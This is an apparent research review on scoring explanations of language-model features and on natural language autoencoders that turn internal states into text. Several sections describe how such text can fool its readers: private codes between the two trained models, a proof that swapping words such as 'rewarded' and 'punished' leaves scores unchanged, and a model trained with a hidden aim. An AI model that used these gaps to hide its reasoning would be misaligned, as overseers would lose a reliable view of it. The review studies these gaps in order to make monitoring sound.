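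Long explanations probably also favour the model. If an explanation listed 20 contexts in which "stop" activates a feature and ten exceptions, a language model could check each token against the whole list, but a person would soon lose track. Current scores do not penalise length, so if the reader applies it correctly, another exception can only help. Paulo and colleagues think that shorter explanations are generally more useful and plan to account for length in future scores.

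A person who has to rate every token may make mistakes through inattention. Ten excerpts of 64 tokens require 640 ratings for one feature, almost all of them zero. Suppose the feature is equally active on five tokens and inactive on the rest. A reader who understands the feature perfectly and finds all five, but mistakenly marks 2% of the inactive tokens, produces about 13 false alarms. These reduce the simulation score, which is the correlation between the ratings and the true activations, from 1 to about 0.53. Balanced accuracy over the same tokens would still be 0.99.

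The evidence on how well people predict activations is mixed. People did better than the simulators of Bills and colleagues, but in the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues they did worse than Gemma. That survey used patches of photographs and only three levels of activation, so it is weak evidence of how well people would rate hundreds of tokens. If people turn out to be much worse at rating that many tokens, a model's lead on simulation would partly reflect people losing patience rather than the model understanding the feature better.

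### Features that only one kind of reader can follow

Some explanations use only everyday words but are still hard for a person to apply. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked two language models to identify writers' native languages from their English essays. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than the small model Qwen3-8B. Suppose a feature is active on English written by native speakers of Japanese. To pick out the right passages, a reader must know which turns of phrase are typical of Japanese speakers. Opus might predict the feature's activations well from this explanation, while Qwen and most people would do badly.

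In this case the model's high score is valid evidence that the explanation fits the feature, but it doesn't show that people could check the explanation themselves. They would have to trust the model or ask someone who has taught English in Japan.

A person can also have the opposite problem, recognising what activates a feature but being unable to put it into words. A reader might see from a few examples that a feature responds to a particular kind of dry humour and sort new passages correctly. If the best available description is "informal comments", any scorer that relies on it will predict activations poorly. Paulo and Belrose's intruder task can detect such features because it requires no written explanation. Scores based on explanations understate how well people understand these features.

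Sometimes a feature is easy to describe by its effect on the model's output, which activation prediction does not measure. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words connected with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. A person told about the effect would understand something important about this feature but might still be unable to predict its activations.

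### Explanations trained for a machine reader

The explanations discussed so far came from people or from models prompted to write for a general reader. A different problem arises when training rewards an explainer for text that another model can use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the most developed example, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA describes a language model's whole internal state at one layer and one token, instead of a single feature.

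An NLA consists of two models that begin as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives the internal state in place of an ordinary word and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads this text and tries to rebuild the state. If h is the state, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, the error is

‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

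the squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a small one. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect rebuilding scores 1. The Claude NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

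This measure resembles a simulation score, since a model reads a description and predicts numbers inside a network. But a simulator normally stays fixed while the explainer writes, whereas an NLA's reader and writer are trained together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the state. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

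The training includes two safeguards. Before the main training, the verbaliser and reconstructor learn from summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting from the style it learned from those summaries. The resulting text is fluent, and Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

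### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that accurately reconstructing a state from a text shows only that the text identifies the state. They imagine a description that makes two claims. One is that the state responds to apologetic vocabulary, such as "sorry" or "unfortunately", and the other is that it represents a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The vocabulary alone may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the state, so the claim about the decision could be missing or false without affecting the score.

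Their other example comes from an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model internally represents Texas before it answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but a reader can learn how the model got from Dallas to Austin only from the first. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score the two descriptions equally. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that in practice the wording would make some difference, because an internal state contains more than one concept.

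In the original experiment, researchers tested the explanation by replacing the model's feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A false account of the feature's role would probably have failed this test, but a reconstruction score does not depend on how the model responds to such changes.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Let π be any rule that rewrites each text as a different text, with no two texts ending up the same. For example, π might swap "rewarded" and "punished" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbaliser applies π to every text z before passing it on, and a new reconstructor R′ reverses the rewriting before it rebuilds the state:

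R′(π(z)) = R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z).

The rebuilt state is identical, so every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the new text would believe the opposite about what the model predicts will be rewarded. So no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a reader will learn the truth from the text.

The proof depends on the reconstructor being free to adapt. An ordinary simulator, not trained alongside the explainer, would read "rewarded" in its usual sense, and the swap would lower the score. Keeping the simulator fixed and separate therefore protects against this, but not if the simulator needs only the gist of the text. Deliberately misleading explanations could exploit the same gap between a good score and a true account.

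### Evidence from trained NLAs

The proof doesn't establish how often the failure occurs in practice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The unaltered text scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The change made a clear difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but masking its content words destroyed the reconstruction. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely on the general subject rather than the details.

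The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the state contains. Much of the detail may never have been in the state. Simple classifiers trained on the states recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the gist.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed private codes: false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor reading the same text mostly stopped relying on this wording but still relied on the true claims. An independent reader can therefore expose such a code, at least in a small artificial world.

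Denamganaï tested whether other models could learn the truth from NLA text. The material came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Qwen2.5-7B processed 96 of these conversations and Gemma-3-12B processed 93, and an NLA for each model described its internal states. For each conversation, a model wrote a short true account and then altered one or two of its claims to produce false versions. A language model read the NLA text and ranked the accounts. Denamganaï measured its gain over the result with shuffled NLA text, as a share of the distance from that result to a perfect ranking:

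gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score).

The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when the same reader saw the transcript instead. NLA text was much better for identifying which conversation a state came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. This fits the claim that NLA text is more useful for identifying states than for describing them.

Both NLAs failed to distinguish true accounts from close false ones, but private codes shared by the verbaliser and reconstructor were not the main reason. On Qwen, a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs did as well as the one trained with the verbaliser. On Gemma, the original reconstructor had some advantage.

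A state at one token also cannot contain everything in a transcript, so part of the loss was unavoidable. Another of Denamganaï's experiments avoids this problem because the state did contain the relevant information. A simple classifier could determine from the internal state whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the NLA text never mentioned the hint.

All of these tests used models as readers, so none directly measures what people learn from NLA text. Some of the evidence is also more favourable. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B either a document or NLA descriptions of a few of the internal states it had while reading that document. With almost every wording of the questions, it identified the author's age group and native language, or the period in which a book was written, more accurately from the descriptions than from the document. The descriptions therefore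 contained useful information that a model outside the training pair could read, though the verbaliser had started as a copy of that model.

Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 steps, and all their main measures improved during the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the text became less informative about a book's historical period and about the methods the model used to solve mathematical problems. One explanation they offer is that details useful for rebuilding the state replaced details useful to someone trying to understand the model. This is the most direct evidence that optimising text for a machine reader can make it less useful for other purposes.

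### The developers' reply and other safeguards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA texts make false claims at a substantial rate, which stays about the same throughout training while the writing gets worse. They do not treat reconstruction as proof that a description is true, and therefore recommend reading several descriptions for recurring themes, giving more weight to specific claims that appear at several tokens, and confirming any conclusion by another method.

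Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for private codes. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced reconstruction only slightly, and the reduction did not grow over training. These changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order. They are less likely to expose a false claim in plain language. If "Tuesday" had come to mean "angry", a French translation would still contain the word for Tuesday, and the reconstructor might still understand it. The researchers think enough training would probably produce a private code eventually, but they have not seen one in their runs.

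Their other defence is that editing a description can change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They rebuilt the state from each version of the description and added the difference to the model. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" made the model more likely to follow an instruction it had been ignoring for the sake of a reward.

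Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal link between the state and the output, but deny that this confirms the description, since a state could have the same effect whether it is a belief about rewards or just a representation of the instructions. They add that the most important descriptions are the hardest to confirm. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme by experiment, but they have no independent record of whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that signs of such a belief increase and decrease as expected when a test becomes more or less realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only how artificial the prompt looks would behave in the same way.

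Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model reconstructs the original text from an internal state, and a separate, fixed model answers questions using only the reconstruction. Rewarding the first model for correct answers raised the average score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.46 to 0.61 over four rounds of training. Over the same rounds, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from under 1% to 28%. The study included no human readers, but few people would find repetitive text easier to read. Keeping the second model fixed prevents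 the two from developing a shared code, but training can still adapt the first model's outputs to the second.

These results are a warning for feature explanations, because Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores to train explainers. At present, explanations are usually optimized for their scores much less strongly. Choi and colleagues, for example, only used their trained simulator to pick the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron. The chosen descriptions scored much lower with a prompted simulator, but the scores of the human expert's descriptions fell by almost the same proportion. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the prompted simulator being weaker, rather than from the chosen wording suiting the trained simulator in particular.

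## When a language model may stand in for a human subject

To use a model's scores in place of human ones, on features that no person has read, a researcher has to accept three premises:

- Models agree with people on the features that both have scored.
- Those features represent the ones that people have not scored.
- The agreement survives a change of scorer, explainer or type of feature.

If all three hold, a model's score on a new feature is a fair estimate of the score a person would get.

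### Agreement on the tested features

Models and people agree fairly well where researchers have compared them. When Paulo and Belrose gave both the intruder task, the rank correlation was 0.85. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings. Neither figure is enough to decide whether a model may replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that such statistics have no accepted cut-off, and they propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer.

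In the test proposed by Calderon and colleagues, at least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. Suppose that on 100 passages the model does better than reader A on 10, reader A does better on 12, and they tie on 78. Reader A is ahead by 2 percentage points. Because people cost more than the model, the model can trail by a small margin and still beat reader A, provided the data rule out a lead as large as that margin. A model passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of the ten datasets they tried, at least one of six models passed.

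*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different people judge different items. It repeatedly draws panels of human judgements, replaces one judgement in each panel with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panels gets meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough. This would suit feature scoring, where many people could each judge a share of the passages. Paulo and Belrose had only two human readers, one fewer than the original test requires.

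### Predicting a feature and imitating a person

Both tests reward a model for agreeing with people. Feature scoring rewards it for correctly predicting whether a passage activates a feature, which can be checked against the recorded activations. There is no such record for a simulated opinion, which is correct only if real people would give the same answer.

A model can be as accurate as a human reader and still make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each judge 80 of 100 passages correctly. They could make the same 20 mistakes and agree on every passage, or make 20 different mistakes each and agree on only 60. Their scores are equal either way, so the model's score is a good estimate of the person's. But we can use the model's mistakes to find where the explanation misleads people only if people make the same mistakes. A model that judged all 100 passages correctly would be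 a worse guide to what the person understands, even though it would predict the feature better than the person does.

Excess accuracy is a known problem in research that uses language models as simulated participants in surveys and experiments. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites an early study that reproduced several classic effects but also found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which models answered more accurately than people do.

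Other results are mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human results had not been significant. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects.

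In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o edit article summaries for a given audience, then gave a similar task to people and kept 30 of them in the analysis. In the simulation, two methods of learning a user's style both appeared to work after one round. With people, only one method improved over time, and the people using it seemed to have just deleted sentences. For an audience of children, GPT-4o's edited summaries were nearly twice as long as people's. The groups of 8 to 13 people were too small to rank the methods, but the simulation alone would not have shown how people edit.

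Feature scoring avoids some of these difficulties because the scorer does not have to adopt anyone's opinions, and its predictions can be checked against the feature's actual activations. The difficulties return when a researcher uses the score to claim that people understand the feature, because the scorer's answers must then match people's answers.

### From tested features to untested ones

High agreement can depend on which items are in the sample. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study in which a model's ratings had closely matched people's, and changed a few words in each to change its meaning. In one, cutting off an old man's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. On a scale from −4 to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o mini's only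 moved from −3.90 to −3.82. Across four models, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded ones.

The original agreement was also less impressive than it looks, because people had rated every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average between −1.9 and 2.4. Scoring every good deed 1 and every bad one −1 would have correlated 0.99 with their ratings. People gave many of the reworded scenarios middling ratings, so those scenarios required finer judgement. The four models are much weaker than current ones, whose ratings may reflect such changes in wording more often.

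A sample of features could mislead in the same way. If half of them respond to single words and the other half have no pattern anyone can find, every competent reader will separate the two halves, and the correlation between readers will be high. That correlation would be little evidence about the features in between, where researchers most need a score. Paulo and Belrose's sample was a better test, since human accuracy was between 30% and 80% for about half of the features. But all of its features came from one small model, so even a strong correlation is weak evidence about the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

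Researchers with access to a dictionary can draw a random sample from all the features they want to generalise to, because the dictionary is a finite list. Social scientists can seldom list every experiment to which they want to generalise. Hullman and colleagues explain that random sampling from a fixed list also deals with leakage, which occurs when a model's training data included some of the test material. Leaked items normally make a model look better than it will be on new material. A random sample contains them in about the same proportion as the whole list, so the model's performance on the sample is still a fair estimate of its performance on the list.

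### A new scorer, explainer or type of feature

Even a random sample validates only the scorer the researcher tested. On the intruder task, for example, the smallest model agreed with people much less than the larger ones did.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published experiments on the usefulness of explanations, replacing the human participants with fourteen models. The experiments included one on teaching people to estimate blood alcohol and one on persuading them to watch a film. For most of the experiments, Kenny and colleagues compared how people and models ranked different kinds of explanation. The average Spearman correlation was 0.65, but it varied by model, from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

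A model that agreed well with humans on one task did not necessarily agree with them on another. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the human ranking of explanations exactly in two experiments, but its correlation with the human ranking was −0.50 in an experiment on improving a medical classifier. Single results are weak evidence, because three of the five experiments compared only three kinds of explanation, and a random ranking of three has a correlation of 0.5 or better half the time.

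Research with personas has a similar problem. *UnexpectedParrots* describes a study in which different models, given the same written description of a person, produced different patterns of answers. Only one model's answers matched the simple expectation that the wording of a choice sways economists less than laypeople.

A new explainer or a new type of feature can also weaken the agreement between model and human scores. The risk is greater with an explainer trained on a model's scores, since its text may suit models better than people. A sample made up mostly of features for single words is a poor guide to agreement on features for grammar or for a writer's native language. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to validate a model against people again for every new application. In feature scoring, that would mean collecting a new human sample after any substantial change to the scorer,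 the explainer or the kind of dictionary.

### Correcting model scores with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of using human data. In heuristic validation, the researcher checks that human and model results resemble each other and then relies on the model alone. They consider this useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them, because resemblance does not rule out systematic error. In statistical calibration, the researcher measures the model's error on a human sample and subtracts it:

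corrected mean = mean model score on all features − mean of (model score − human score) on the features that people read

Suppose a model scores 1,000 features and the mean score is 0.80. People score a random sample of 50 of them, and their mean score is 0.06 lower than the model's on the same 50. The corrected mean for all 1,000 features is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74.

If the differences between model and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of their mean is 0.20/√50, or about 0.028. If the 1,000 features scored by the model are themselves a sample from a larger dictionary, and scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total standard error rises only to about 0.029. The 95% interval for the corrected mean then runs from about 0.68 to 0.80. Scoring another million features with the model would barely narrow this interval, but having people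 score 200 features instead of 50 would roughly halve its width.

The correction applies to the average, not to individual features. A feature with a model score of 0.80 might have a human score of about 0.74, but with a standard deviation of 0.20, the human score could easily be 0.54 or 0.94.

The 50 human scores would also give an estimate on their own. If they have a standard deviation of 0.25, its standard error is 0.035. Adding the model's scores therefore improves the precision about as much as having people read 25 more features. If the standard deviation of the human scores were only 0.20, the model's scores would add nothing. A more flexible formula allows for this by giving the model a weight λ:

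corrected mean = H₅₀ − λ·(M₅₀ − M₁₀₀₀)

H₅₀ and M₅₀ are the human and model means on the 50 features, and M₁₀₀₀ is the model's mean on all 1,000. Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. If the samples are large enough, choosing λ to minimise the variance makes the estimate at least as precise as the human scores alone.

Adding simulated responses to human ones has brought modest gains in social science. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. Feature scoring is closer to labelling text than to moral choice, and Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains in tasks such as labelling, where people's answers vary less.

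The correction works even if the model is a poor scorer, but it depends on the human sample. People have to read a random selection of the features, or one with known selection probabilities, and the scorer's training data must not include their answers. The readers also have to be the kind of people the claim is about. A correction based on crowd workers estimates how well crowd workers would do, which may be much worse than how a careful reader would do.

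### Comparing two dictionaries

A model with a small average error can still rank two dictionaries in the wrong order. Let m be a dictionary's mean model score, h its mean human score, and e = m − h the model's error. For dictionaries A and B,

m_A − m_B = (h_A − h_B) + (e_A − e_B).

If the model's error is the same for both dictionaries, it cancels out when their mean scores are compared. Kenny and colleagues use this to show that the model ranks the dictionaries in the same order as people do if its two errors differ by less than the two human means do. Suppose people average 0.70 on dictionary A and 0.67 on dictionary B. If the model scores A too high by 0.02 and B too high by 0.07, its means are 0.72 and 0.74, and the order reverses. This could happen if more of B's explanations used specialist terms that the model knows and people do not.

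Hullman and colleagues similarly warn about any analysis in which a model's errors are related to the variable under study. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Correcting each dictionary separately removes this bias, but detecting small differences requires many human readings. With 50 features from each dictionary and the same standard deviation of 0.20, the corrected difference has a standard error of 0.04. That is too large to detect a gap like the 0.03 in fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues reported between two SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. People would have to read about 360 features from each dictionary for a gap of 0.03 to be twice its standard error.

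Using human subjects need not be very expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost of their 2025 crowd study from an estimated $108,000 to $720, or about $4 per explanation, through careful sampling and better ways of combining answers. At that price, testing explanations of 360 features from each of two dictionaries would cost about $2,900. Their workers judged images, though, and text passages would probably take longer.

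### Whose understanding counts

These corrections treat human scores as the target, consistent with Paulo and Belrose's view that human judgement is the gold standard. The alternative view is that if models will be reading the explanations, they need to be readable only by models.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) take this second approach to data-analysis tools in *Agentic-imodels*. Their tools fit a statistical model to a table of data and print the result as text. GPT-4o reads only that text and answers questions about the fitted model, such as what it predicts for a given input. These questions replace the experiments with people used in earlier work on interpretable models. A coding agent then repeatedly rewrites the tools to improve both their predictions and GPT-4o's answers.

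On a benchmark of 13 data-analysis problems, access to the new tools improved the results of four AI agents by 8% to 73%. The agents ran on models other than GPT-4o, so the benefit extended beyond the model used for scoring. However, GPT-4o graded the final analyses by comparing them with those of human experts.

Explanations meant for models should be judged by whether they improve performance on a real task, and a high score from a model reader cannot replace that evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for a hidden aim that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Sonnet could find the cause of Haiku's behaviour without access to the training data when it had descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, but features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

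The two positions conflict when people need to check the models' conclusions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that interpretability depends on the conjecture that AI systems use few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding. Scores from model readers cannot test this, because a concept that only machines could follow would still score highly. Comparing human and model scores on the same features would be a better test. Features on which models score well but people score badly would be candidates for such concepts, although people would understand some of them once unfamiliar terms were defined.

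Human judgement is the gold standard only for measuring what people understand. Whether an explanation fits a feature depends on the feature's activations, which people can get wrong.

### Evidence for each use

The evidence a researcher needs depends on what the scores are for.

| Use | What has to be true | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a pipeline | Changes that raise model scores usually raise human scores too | Model scores from a fixed scorer, a check with an unrelated scorer, and a human test of the final version |
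| Ranking dictionaries by how well people understand them | The scorer's error is the same for each dictionary, or the researcher has corrected for it | A random human sample from each dictionary, large enough for the gap in question |
| Supplying explanations to other models | Those models do better with the explanations | Their results on the task with and without the explanations |
| Claiming that people understand a feature | People predict the feature better with the explanation | Several people tested on that feature with and without the explanation |

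Tuning requires the least evidence, because a later human test can catch a bad choice. *ConSim* (2025) describes its simulated users as an approximation that can justify investing in human studies. Repeating a simulation can show that a model's ranking is stable, but not that people would agree with it. In the experiments by Kenny and colleagues, about 100 responses per model were enough to recover 93% of the pairwise orderings in that model's full results.

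A claim about human understanding requires the most support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, defines how useful an explanation is to people as the gain in accuracy that Hase and Bansal measured.

Suppose one group of people judges 75 of 100 passages correctly with a feature's explanation, and another group judges 55 of 100 correctly without it. The explanation's usefulness is 0.20, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.33 if the judgements are independent. If each group were a single person, the difference might only reflect those two people's skill, so each group needs several readers. The review also recommends measuring whether different people interpret the same explanation the same way. Two hundred judgements per feature is far too many for a whole dictionary, but feasible for the few features that a safety argument might depend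 on.
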